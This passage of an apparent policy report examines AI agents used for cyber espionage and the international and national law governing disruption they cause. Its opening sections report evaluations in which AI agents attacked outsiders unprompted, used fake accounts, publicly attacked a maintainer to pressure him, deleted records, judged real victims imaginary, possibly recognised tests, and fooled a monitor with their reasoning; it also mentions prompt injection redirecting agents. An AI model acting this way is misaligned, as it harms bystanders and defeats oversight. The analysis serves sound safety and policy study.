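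A tasking usually comes at the start of an operation, hundreds of steps before a difficult decision. It might still work better than Anthropic's reminders did, because it could keep the agent from starting on a harmful course, whereas Anthropic inserted the reminders when the model was already on one.

In the summer of 2026, agents running OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had ordered the attack, which the agents carried out while pursuing an assigned task. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated how the agents behaved and worked together. Järviniemi and colleagues cite this incident, and others involving models from Meta and Google, as evidence that the problem extends beyond one developer.

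AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but there is at least one related case. According to Anthropic, after a maintainer rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to reconsider. It too put pressure on a stranger who stood in the way of its task, though it did not break into anything.

Such incidents seem uncommon. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no others as severe as its four. But most of those models probably had no way to reach an outsider's system, so the search does not show how often a model would attack if it could.

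### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, running each exercise several times, to find out whether the July attack was a fluke. Each agent started with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. The researchers recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
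|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
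| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did, while the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 held back mostly when it thought an attack would not work, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have attacked. Opus 4.8 might also have attacked more often if it had not reached its text limit before the end of 153 of its 200 runs.

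These percentages apply to agents that were already stuck, and they depend heavily on the exercise. In Anthropic's simulation, based on Mythos 5's incident, Mythos 5 took harmful actions about 80 percent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent or less in AISI's simulation.

### Why good results may not be reassuring

A model that recognises that its behaviour is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Claude models, which attacked less, considered it much more often, so their better scores could reflect better behaviour or only a better ability to recognise tests.

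Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs. If all of those runs were good evidence, its true attack rate would probably be below about 1 percent. But suppose, for illustration, that it recognised the test in 270 of them and always behaved well when it did. Only the other 30 would be evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a task is genuine, and its true attack rate on such tasks could be almost 10 percent. If it recognised the test every time, the result would be almost useless for predicting its behaviour on genuine tasks.

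AISI and Anthropic disagree about how to interpret the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute it to better training. In Anthropic's September study, adding exercises meant to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which is some evidence for training. Better training may explain part of the improvement.

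A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may look worse than it is, because it may attack in the belief that nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it was right. Its 32 percent figure may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real person. But Mythos 5 said much the same in July and was wrong, so a model's belief that its victims are imaginary is not a good reason to ignore an attack.

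### From a test to an operation

Anthropic considers this kind of behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That assessment does not apply to collection agents, because their controllers would be telling them to carry one out.

The tests remain relevant to espionage even though the filters were missing. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But such filters would also obstruct a collection agent's assigned work, so its controllers would have to remove them, trick the model as the hackers in the 2025 campaign did, or choose a model without them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 without these filters to invited organisations for defensive work.

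A real intelligence service would probably give its agent better orders, including one not to draw attention to itself by harassing strangers. The replays suggest that an explicit prohibition helps a great deal. But AISI's researchers wrote their prohibition after they knew which attack they wanted to prevent. A controller writing orders in advance would have to rule out a whole class of actions.

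Attacking an outsider can also be a normal way to spy. The SolarWinds hackers did broadly what Mythos 5 was trying to do to the open-source project. An access-only tasking would permit such an attack unless the tasking named the allowed targets. In AISI's test, the attack was clearly wrong because the real internet was not a target.

The agent would also know that its targets were real. This would remove the excuse that Mythos 5 used most, and might make the agent more careful. But it could also weaken a restraint, because several of the better-behaved models held back when they decided that an attack was out of bounds or would cause harm. A collection agent's controllers have already asked it to act against real people, so it can't stop just because a person is real, and has to judge whether a particular system or action is permitted. Opus 4.7 may be a closer precedent than Mythos 5, because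 it knew that its victim was real and was wrong only about whether it had permission.

Even on a real operation, an agent would sometimes have reason to wonder whether a server was genuine, because defenders set up decoys to catch intruders. An agent prone to motivated reasoning might conclude that a fragile server was a decoy and stop being careful with it.

Supervision is harder to compare, because AISI had no system watching the agents as they worked, and a spy service has stronger reasons to watch its own. But supervisors who rely on an agent's explanations may be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that nothing was real. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

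The tests are much stronger evidence that agents act opportunistically than that they cause disruption. Agents deceived people and entered systems without permission, but the reported incidents involved little damage apart from the records that Opus 4.7 deleted. The tests also do not show how often an agent would switch off a security program or lock out an administrator to keep collecting intelligence.

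They were also short compared with a spying operation. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that such failures matter more as people give models long tasks without supervision. An agent that stayed in a mail server for three years would summarise its own work many times, and a summary can repeat a mistake or leave out a limit on what the agent may do. Mythos 5's summary in the July attack described real people as "personas", and the researchers had to correct this before running their replays. In Anthropic's incident, the share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems fell to nearly zero after one summary and rose to about 40 percent after the next. There seems to be no public test of whether an agent would still follow an order not to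 disrupt anything after months of summarising its own work.

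## International law when spying breaks something

A spy who breaks into a foreign ministry's mail server almost certainly commits a crime under that country's law. International law, which governs how states treat one another, does not prohibit most spying, but spying that breaks something is more likely to violate it.

Lawyers usually start with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which gives a group of experts' views on how existing law applies to cyber operations. It came out of a project at NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia, but it represents only the experts' own views, according to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page. No state has to follow it, though several have endorsed its tests.

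### Rule 32: lawful spying, unlawful methods

Under the manual's Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but "the method by which it is carried out might do so", as CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* quotes it. The experts' commentary gives an example very close to the ministry case. A state's officials violate another country's sovereignty if they hack into computers there to copy data and cause a loss of functionality in the process, even though they wanted only the data. Loss of functionality means that a system stops working as intended.

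The experts added, in a passage Herpig quotes, that if one aspect of a cyber espionage operation is unlawful, the espionage is unlawful too. Read literally, this means that an agent that had quietly copied mail for three years could make the whole operation illegal by crashing the server once. A government in this position would probably argue that only the crash was illegal, so that it could repair the server and keep reading the mail.

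CCDCOE reports that a minority of the experts thought espionage creates an exception for some operations that would otherwise be illegal. The argument is that states have always spied on one another and expect to be spied on. But customary international law comes from what states do in the belief that the law allows or requires it, and states spy in secret and rarely claim a legal right to do so when caught. Even if there is an exception for gathering information, it is hard to see why it should cover breaking the machine that holds the information.

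Some spying is unlawful even if it disrupts nothing. Diplomatic and consular law protects official correspondence, and in CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, a worked example for lawyers, a state breaks that law just by getting into the email accounts of another state's consular officers. The ministry's server may well hold messages to and from its embassy in the spying country. An agent that copied those messages could put its government in breach even if it fully obeyed an access-only tasking.

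### Rule 4: when damage violates sovereignty

Rule 4 of the manual forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, which is its authority over its own territory. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 article on the international-law blog EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholar Tsvetelina van Benthem summarises the two grounds for finding a violation. An operation can infringe the state's territorial integrity, or it can interfere with or take over "inherently governmental functions", such as holding elections or collecting taxes.

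To decide whether an operation violated territorial integrity, the experts looked at how serious its effects were. Physical damage was the easiest case. They agreed that a loss of functionality could also be enough, but disagreed about how severe it had to be. Some would count it only if physical parts had to be repaired or replaced. Others would also count a computer that needs its operating system reinstalled. They could not agree on anything milder, such as planting malware, altering data or temporarily interrupting a service.

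A persistence change is therefore hard to classify when an agent makes it. If the agent alters how the mail server handles updates, nothing stops working at first, and many of the experts would see no violation. If an update conflicts with the change a month later and the server fails, it seems right to treat the failure as an effect of the intrusion, since it would not have happened otherwise. But the ministry would have to show that the agent's change caused the failure, and when Belgacom's mail failed after an update, even Microsoft couldn't find the cause.

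The ground based on governmental functions doesn't require damage. A foreign ministry conducts diplomacy by email, so an agent that stopped its mail during a week of negotiations could violate sovereignty even if the server later restarted undamaged. If the agent stopped a furniture company's mail instead, damage would be the only available ground.

### Where governments draw the line

Only 37 states had published a national position on how international law applies in cyberspace by October 2026, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). The African Union and the European Union have also issued collective positions, so more than 37 governments are on record. Governments disagree most about sovereignty.

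Britain accepts sovereignty as a general principle but denies that it is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. Below the level of force, the British government mainly asks whether an operation is a prohibited intervention, which means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. An accidental crash doesn't coerce anyone, so on this view a spying agent could do a lot of accidental damage without breaking the ban on intervention.

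The United States has come close to adopting the British position. In 2020 the Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, said there was not enough consistent state practice to show a general ban on entering foreign networks without consent. He added that international law did not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involved some physical or virtual intrusion. A year later the United States told the United Nations (UN) that an operation below the level of force could be unlawful "in certain circumstances". It did not specify those circumstances, but said the clearest examples of lawful operations were those with little or no effect.

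France, at the other extreme, treats "any unauthorised penetration" of its systems by another state as a breach of sovereignty, as CCDCOE quotes it, and Iran has said something similar. The African Union's 2024 position condemns spying on data held on a state's territory, even if the spying does no harm. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) defends this position against the Tallinn experts. The ordinary rule on sovereignty has never required harm. A soldier who crosses a border without permission violates sovereignty even if the soldier touches nothing. Anyone who thinks computers are different therefore has to show that the rule has changed for them. One objection is that hackers break into foreign systems all the time and few victims call it illegal, but many victims don't know they were hacked, and others may prefer to keep quiet.

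If France and the African Union are right, a spy already acts unlawfully on entering a system. A crash during the operation makes that breach worse, but affects only how much the victim can claim.

Most other governments that have stated a view fall between these positions. Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed the Tallinn test. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of 27 of NATO's 32 members. Seventeen had national positions by early 2026, and the other ten were covered only by an EU declaration of November 2024. Kasper and Veersalu conclude that most allies would treat substantial harm on another state's territory as a breach, disregard negligible effects, and judge everything else case by case on its scope, scale, impact and severity.

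States still disagree in their newer statements. In 2025 New Zealand said that sovereignty does not prohibit every unauthorized intrusion, or every cyber activity with effects abroad. It also left room for measures with "minimally destructive effects" against malicious hackers. Thailand took a stricter position that year, and South Korea called its view close to Thailand's, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. Belgium published a position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026.

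*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off for governments between a strict rule, which protects a state from foreign hackers, and a loose one, which leaves its own hackers free to work abroad. This helps explain the British position but not the French one, since France presumably hacks foreign networks too and would be condemning its own spies.

A new edition of the manual may narrow the gaps. CCDCOE began work on *Tallinn Manual 3.0* in 2021 and invited contributions from experts around the world. The project's director, Michael Schmitt, said that wide consultation would help the manual reflect all reasonable views. The new edition does not seem to have come out yet.

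### Whose act is it?

To hold a state legally responsible, someone has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke one of its obligations. These rules come mainly from a text that the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, completed in 2001. States and courts treat most of it as customary law.

Investigators first have to work out who carried out the intrusion (technical attribution) before lawyers can determine whether it counts as the act of a state (legal attribution). Legal attribution is fairly simple if an intelligence service ran the agent. The service is an organ of the state, so whatever it does in its official role is the state's act, even if an official exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions. In 1929, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after soldiers demanded money from a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when he did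 not pay. Nobody had ordered this, but the soldiers had used their rank and weapons to do it.

The Commission wrote this rule for people and institutions, and an AI agent is neither. But the state would probably still be responsible for what the agent does. If the agent is a tool, using it is the act of the officials who started it, just as firing a missile would be, even if the missile goes off course. If a court instead compared the agent to an official who had ignored orders, the state would also be responsible. A state can sometimes claim that its officials hacked someone in their own time, as one does in CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, but an agent running on an intelligence service's computers doesn't act in a private capacity.

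The British tests of July 2026 come close to a real example. AISI's agents attacked an open-source project, and although nobody had ordered the attack, it probably counts as Britain's conduct under these rules because AISI is part of the government. The attack didn't necessarily break international law, since no harm is known to have resulted and it would also matter whether the people and systems involved were abroad.

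A state's responsibility for a hack by an AI agent depends heavily on who runs the agent. In September 2026 the BBC reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorization, an incident van Benthem mentions. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that the US government was directing the agent, so the hack was not an act of the United States. Australia could at most argue that the United States should have prevented it. Most NATO allies think a state has a binding duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for such acts, but the United States and Britain do not yet consider it binding in cyberspace. Even if the duty were binding, the US government can hardly have known in advance what OpenAI's agent would do.

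Attributing a contractor's conduct to a state is harder. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, or if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Trump's August 2026 program would give companies written approval and direction for each operation, so attribution should be easy as long as the company's agent stays within the approval. If the agent goes further, the victim has a weaker case, because under the Commission's commentary a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. But if the extra step was part of the approved job, such as crashing a server while copying its files, the state would have trouble denying responsibility. A state that kept effective control of the operation could be responsible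 even if the company ignored a particular instruction.

Someone else might also take over the agent. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) explains how text hidden in an email or a web page can redirect an AI system that reads it. Suppose a third country plants such text in the ministry's mail, and the agent deletes the mailbox. The country that sent the agent would probably share responsibility with the third country, even if it said it had lost control of the agent, because it put the agent on the server and let it read untrusted text. If the ministry's own defenders planted the text, they would have contributed to their own loss and could claim less for it.

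### Does anyone have to intend the damage?

The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of fault. Whether intention matters depends on the rule the state broke. An accidental crash is very unlikely to be a prohibited intervention, because intervention requires coercion, which is hard to do by accident.

Sovereignty is different, and van Benthem asks whether the obligation to respect it includes any mental element. The Tallinn test is mostly about effects, and the experts' example of a spying operation that causes a loss of functionality does not require anyone to have wanted the loss. It also seems unfair to make the victim prove what a foreign service was thinking. The best argument for requiring a mental element is that states should not be found to have broken the law because of accidents they could not have foreseen. That may be right for van Benthem's example, in which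 a state runs an AI system to defend itself and the system attacks another country without its operators' knowledge. The argument is much weaker for a spy, who enters the foreign system on purpose and without permission and fails to foresee only the consequences.

Csernatoni and Pawlak write that existing frameworks assume that humans control operations and that the intent behind them can be attributed to a state. They say agents that exceed their original parameters complicate this, but that states remain legally responsible for the operations they deploy. They expect the main difficulty to be evidence, which seems right. Liability for an outage should not usually depend on what the agent "intended", but the victim still has to show whose agent it was, and investigators may have to work from fabricated or misleading machine-generated records.

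The state might instead plead force majeure, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to comply. A typical example is a storm that pushes a military aircraft into foreign airspace. An agent's unexpected decision fits poorly, because a state cannot use the excuse if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. After the tests of 2026, a government would struggle to claim it did not know that an agent might exceed its orders.

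These questions predate the current agents. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, eds., 2021), a volume for CCDCOE, addresses them, as does *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024), written for the Australian Army. Neither could discuss an agent like those in the July tests, which chose victims their operators had never heard of.

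### Stopping, repairing and responding

A state that is violating its international obligations must stop the violation. If an agent is keeping the ministry's mail server offline, its controllers must end the outage. If the whole operation was unlawful, as the passage from the Tallinn experts implies, they must end the operation too. Deleting the implant may not be enough, because a changed update setting could bring the server down again next month. The controllers would need either to reverse the change or to tell the ministry about it.

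The state also owes full reparation. It should restore things to how they were if it can, and pay for any remaining losses, such as the cost of replacing computers. Where neither is enough, it may owe an acknowledgement, an expression of regret or a formal apology. These obligations are awkward for an intelligence service because it cannot pay for a damaged server without admitting that it was in the system.

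If the responsible state refuses, the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts allowed in response to another state's breach. The ministry's government might disable a server that controls the agent, or suspend a trade obligation, since a response to a cyber operation need not be a cyber operation. Countermeasures must be proportionate, may not involve force, and must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. The victim should normally demand compliance first, unless it has to act urgently to protect its rights. Sanctions and expulsions like those that followed SolarWinds usually don't need this justification because they are lawful, though unfriendly.

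Countermeasures are therefore of limited use against a short outage. By the time the ministry identifies the intruder, the mail may have been working for months, and the victim state can only demand reparation. The state has no duty to publish its evidence, according to the allied positions that ComplexDiscovery summarises, but if it blames the wrong country, its countermeasure is itself unlawful. That mistake is easier to make now that many groups use the same AI hacking tools.

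A victim state that doesn't know who is behind an agent may be able to plead necessity. This plea allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It could cover disabling a computer in a third country if an unidentified agent were using it to shut down hospitals, but hardly if the agent were using it to read a ministry's mail.

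### What "intentionally damages" leaves out

UN members have also agreed on voluntary norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of these, from 2015, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that violates its obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use in providing services to the public.

A spy whose AI agent accidentally wrecks a power company's server has not intentionally damaged anything. The words "otherwise impairs" might still cover the accident, because "intentionally" applies only to the damage. But it would be odd if an accident breached the norm when it impaired a service and not when it only destroyed a machine. It seems more likely that the drafters were thinking of deliberate attacks and never considered accidents during spying.

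The norm also applies only to activity that already breaches a state's other legal obligations. A government that does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule could argue that an accident it caused broke no obligation and so did not breach the norm. The wording also does not cover hidden access that has not yet affected a service, however dangerous.

Herpig adds that states have no common definition of critical infrastructure. Each decides for itself what counts, and some keep their lists secret. Germany's cybersecurity law covers only some of its hospitals, so someone who strictly followed the norm and German law could treat the smaller ones as unprotected. An agent told to avoid critical infrastructure would have the same problem, since a public list might be incomplete or might not exist.

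### Force, armed attack and accidents

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states. Allies that have published positions all judge a cyber operation by its effects, and the prohibition applies if those effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. Allies often mention damaged infrastructure or a downed aircraft, and many would also consider severe economic harm.

Most states distinguish a use of force from an armed attack, which is graver and gives the victim a right to use force in self-defence. The victim of a lesser use of force must rely on other remedies, such as countermeasures or a plea of necessity. The United States does not make this distinction, as Richard Visek, then the State Department's acting legal adviser, acknowledged in 2024. On the American view, any spying accident that amounted to a use of force would be grave enough to justify a forcible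 response.

The Tallinn experts considered almost exactly this case: one state spies on another and unexpectedly causes significant damage to its infrastructure. Most thought this could be an armed attack, because only the scale and effects mattered, not the intention. A minority were unwilling to call it one. The International Court of Justice gave the minority some support in 2003, in a case between Iran and the United States over attacks on shipping in the Persian Gulf. In deciding whether there had been an armed attack on the United States, the court considered whether a mine had been laid "with the specific intention of harming" American ships.

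The difference has less practical effect than it seems, because force in self-defence must be necessary, and if the agent has crashed and nothing further is coming, there is usually no attack left to stop. The majority of the experts accepted that this would be a serious obstacle to a forcible response. The obstacle would be smaller if the same agent were still inside a dozen other systems, because the victim could reasonably fear that those would fail next.

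### One agent, three levels of harm

Suppose that an intelligence service sends out one agent under an access-only tasking, and that only the damage differs.

In the mildest case, the agent's implant stops the foreign ministry's mail server for an hour, and a restart fixes it. Nobody has to replace a part or reinstall anything, so the outage probably falls short of what the Tallinn experts agreed was a loss of functionality. The ministry could argue that the agent interfered with diplomacy, but most governments would probably treat one hour as negligible. Britain would see no breach, while France and the African Union would consider the break-in itself a breach. If the agent read protected embassy correspondence, other governments might also see a breach on that separate ground. The ministry could demand that the spying stop and ask for the cost of the investigation, but it would more likely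 protest, or say nothing and watch the agent.

Suppose the agent disables a core router while trying to copy its traffic, cutting the country off from the internet for two days, as Edward Snowden said the NSA had done to Syria. If technicians have to replace the router, this meets even the strictest Tallinn test. The outage probably also interferes with governmental functions, since officials can't process taxes or benefits online. Almost all governments that accept a rule of sovereignty would call this a breach.

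Some may not consider disruption alone a violation of international law. In an example from Chatham House, the London policy institute, a state shuts down another country's dominant internet platform for three days, causing only inconvenience. Chatham House finds a violation only if the shutdown directly affects the targeted state's exercise of its sovereign functions. A national outage would almost certainly do that, but an outage at one popular email provider might not.

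The strangest result comes from the British position, under which accidentally cutting off a country's internet for two days would be lawful unless some other obligation applied. The outage would do great harm, but an accident coerces nobody, and without physical damage comparable to that of an ordinary attack, it would probably not be force. A British minister would have trouble defending this result if Britain were the country cut off.

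During those two days, information would be the most valuable thing the victim could demand. If the agent's controllers know which router failed and what they changed, telling the victim could shorten the outage by many hours. The duty to stop a continuing breach gives the victim a strong basis for this demand, if it knows whom to ask. The victim could also threaten countermeasures, but cutting off the other country's internet would be dangerous because it could stop hospitals and emergency calls from working there too.

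In the worst case, the agent enters a hospital's network to copy a minister's medical records. One of its queries freezes the system that tells nurses which drugs to give, and several patients die before the staff can switch to paper. For states that accept sovereignty as a rule, there is little doubt that this violates it. An essay published by ESIL, the European Society of International Law, argues that sovereignty can address malicious operations against health infrastructure. A breach that depends on effects should still count when the operation was careless rather than malicious. Britain's attorney general said in 2022 that disrupting essential medical care could be a prohibited intervention, but this case would still lack the coercion that such an intervention requires.

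The deaths also make this the only one of the three cases that most states might seriously consider a use of force. If only the effects count, killing several patients with a computer is much like killing them with a bomb, although a few deaths may not reach the scale of an armed attack. The United States might not require that scale. The spying state would point out that it wanted only a file, and would probably question whether the crash caused the deaths. Neither argument would remove its duty to pay for the harm it did cause.

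The hospital's government would have to choose its response before it knew much of this. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, investigators of a hospital hack are only moderately certain that the original data is unaltered, and they can't rule out that the intruder still has access. Investigators of the fatal crash might similarly find an implant and a frozen server but be unable to tell whether the agent was still there or whether anyone had meant to stop the drugs. The best evidence of an accident would be the agent's orders and logs, which would be held by the state that sent it.

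## Rules and proposals for limiting disruption by collection agents

International law mostly deals with outages after they happen. Some national laws, most directly the Dutch one, require an intelligence service to consider the risk of an outage before it hacks anything.

### The Dutch rule on technical risks

Under an intelligence act that took effect in May 2018, the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, each need their minister's permission to hack. Permission lasts at most three months at a time, and the request must describe the technical risks. The service may not start until an independent board, the TIB, rules that the permission is lawful.

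*Bijlage II* (2020), an annex to a report by CTIVD, the committee that supervises both services, traces the rule to a public consultation. Respondents had warned that the flaws and implants a service uses can endanger everyone else who relies on the same computer or software. The government replied that national security sometimes has to come first, but that a minister can properly weigh it against the risks to other users only after seeing those risks, as far as the service can foresee them.

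The act does not specify what a description must contain. The TIB looks for risks to the availability and integrity of computer systems, including those of vital infrastructure and of companies that are not targets. It also considers whether outsiders could misuse what the service installs, whether they could learn of the flaw it exploits, and what might follow if the target discovers the hack, such as reprisals. The failed mail at Belgacom and the weakly protected web shells on the Exchange servers would both count among these risks.

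According to CTIVD, a service may not understand the risks until it is inside a system, so it should keep reassessing them, including the risk of keeping its access open, and report the results whenever it asks to renew its permission. This process suits persistence changes but is less suited to an agent's other choices, which could number in the thousands between renewals.

The act also allows only qualified specialists to hack. This rule rests on the assumption that the person who understands the risks also chooses the steps. When the hacking ends, the service must try to remove its tools and make a record if it can't. Parliament required only an effort because removal can do disproportionate harm, for instance to a third party whose computer the service used to reach its target.

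### What the temporary act changed

In 2024 the Dutch parliament loosened these rules for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs against the Netherlands, chiefly Russia and China. Under the *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma* (Staatsblad, 2024), a request to enter a computer in such an investigation no longer has to describe the technical risks. Instead, the supervisory committee, the CTIVD, watches for those risks during the operation.

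If the committee thinks the technical risks make an operation unlawful, it can send the minister a provisional finding. The minister has three days to respond. The committee then makes a binding decision, which the minister must carry out within another three days. The committee can end the hacking, order the service to destroy the data, or do both. The minister can appeal to the Council of State, but an appeal does not suspend the decision unless a judge grants interim relief.

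The services apparently still describe some risks. A later letter from the ministers mentions a trial request that described "known risks", and CTIVD refers to guidance in the explanatory memorandum on how abstract such descriptions should be.

The temporary act treats scanning differently, allowing the head of a service to approve a scan of a foreign network without asking the minister or the TIB. A request to scan apparently still has to describe the technical risks, because the exemption from describing them covers only entry. However, only the head of the service has to read the request. In one of Duggan's examples, a scan was enough to freeze a chip factory's production system, so the stage that needs only the least senior approval can already cause disruption.

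A good argument for supervising an agent during the operation is that nobody can foresee all its steps, so a description written beforehand will be incomplete. But the committee's procedure could take six days, and its powers do not include repair. Ending the operation and destroying the stolen mail would not restart the ministry's server. A better system would keep the written description and add supervision.

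The act has had little testing. It took effect on 1 July 2024, but problems with the committee's premises kept it from supervising the act fully, and the TIB would not assess requests that the committee could not supervise. As a result, *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (Rijkaart and Brekelmans, 2025), the letter from the two responsible ministers, reported only one request under the technical-risk provision, as a pilot. The committee was ready to supervise nearly the whole act from 1 October 2025. By December it had discussed a few cases with the services but had made no binding finding that a service had acted unlawfully. With so few cases, this is almost no evidence of whether the services were careful.

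The overseers and the services also disagreed about the act's benefits. TIB (2025) told parliament that hacking under the act had not produced the significant extra intelligence its supporters intended, but that it was too early to judge fully. The ministers wrote that the parts of the act the services could use had made them faster and more flexible.

The act expires in mid-2028, four years after it took effect. A draft bill, *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, would replace both laws and put advance review and later supervision in one body, which the TIB and the CTIVD both wanted. It would also require the services to record their use of "risk applications", a category of algorithms and other automated tools that may include collection agents.

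### Canada's overlapping permissions

Canada's signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), has separate legal mandates for foreign intelligence and active cyber operations, but both can allow disruption. Under the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019), a foreign intelligence authorization may permit the agency to install, copy, modify, disrupt or delete "anything on or through the global information infrastructure". The act uses the same list for cyber operations.

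Foreign intelligence work and active cyber operations differ more in the approvals they need than in the acts they permit. The minister responsible for the agency authorizes foreign intelligence work, and the authorization normally takes effect only after an independent Intelligence Commissioner approves it. An active cyber operation needs the foreign minister's request or consent, but not the commissioner's approval. A Canadian collection agent could therefore disrupt a ministry's mail within the terms of its authorization and cause a diplomatic dispute, even though the foreign minister never had to approve the operation.

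The rules on serious harm also differ. In a cyber operation, the agency must not cause death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence, or wilfully try to obstruct justice or democracy. Parliament did not apply these prohibitions to foreign intelligence. An intelligence authorization must still be reasonable and proportionate, which should exclude most dangerous operations, but that depends on what dangers the minister foresees. An agent that freezes a hospital's drug system while looking for a file could do more harm than many operations the prohibitions cover.

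The act lets a cyber operation acquire information only under an intelligence or cybersecurity authorization. An agent sent to disrupt therefore needs separate permission to collect, even though an agent sent to collect may already have permission to disrupt. Parliament seems to have worried more about Canadians' private information than about foreign servers.

The minister can choose which activities to authorize, and could come close to an access-only tasking by leaving out disruption and deletion. But the minister may also permit anything "reasonably necessary to maintain the covert nature of the activity". An agent could read that as permission to silence an alarm or hold back an update, so an access-only authorization would have to limit that clause too.

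### American rules on military AI

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, would not fill this gap. It requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but its 2023 edition excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Even without that exclusion, an agent that reads a ministry's mail would be hard to classify as a weapon.

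On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. The new memorandum kept the earlier language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. It still calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

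As a result, an agency has no clear point at which someone outside the project must ask what a collection agent might break. The memorandum holds commanders personally accountable for preventing AI from censoring speech, embedding ideological bias or enabling unauthorized surveillance, but none of those obligations covers damage to a foreign server.

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. An article in Small Wars Journal suggested that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. The update could also have changed the exclusion for cyberspace, so the 2023 text may not reflect the current rules. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to develop common testing standards and plan a test range for national security AI. The range could help in testing collection agents if it includes realistic networks.

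Another provision requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Without this rule, a company could end a government operation halfway through. But Anthropic interrupted the 2025 espionage campaign by closing the hackers' accounts. Under this provision, a supplier that saw an American agent damaging bystanders' servers might need approval before shutting it off.

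The technology is moving into use. In *AI-Cyber Operations*, an August 2026 article, Just Security cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model in offensive cyber operations, a term that can include spying. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the US Army's cyber research institute, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) use the term "control deficit" for the growing gap between what such agents can do and people's means of governing them. They argue that weak technology, misplaced or missing trust and poor governance make one another worse. For example, an agency might approve a broad mission because it trusts an agent it has never properly tested.

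### Three proposals

In their 2021 essay, *Responsible Cyber Offense*, Adams, Aitel, Perkovich and Work proposed judging cyber operations largely by how carefully the intruders conduct them. By that standard, they accepted the SolarWinds operation and criticised the Exchange web shells. The standard is practical because investigators can apply it without knowing what the hackers intended, for example by reading the code and finding a weak password.

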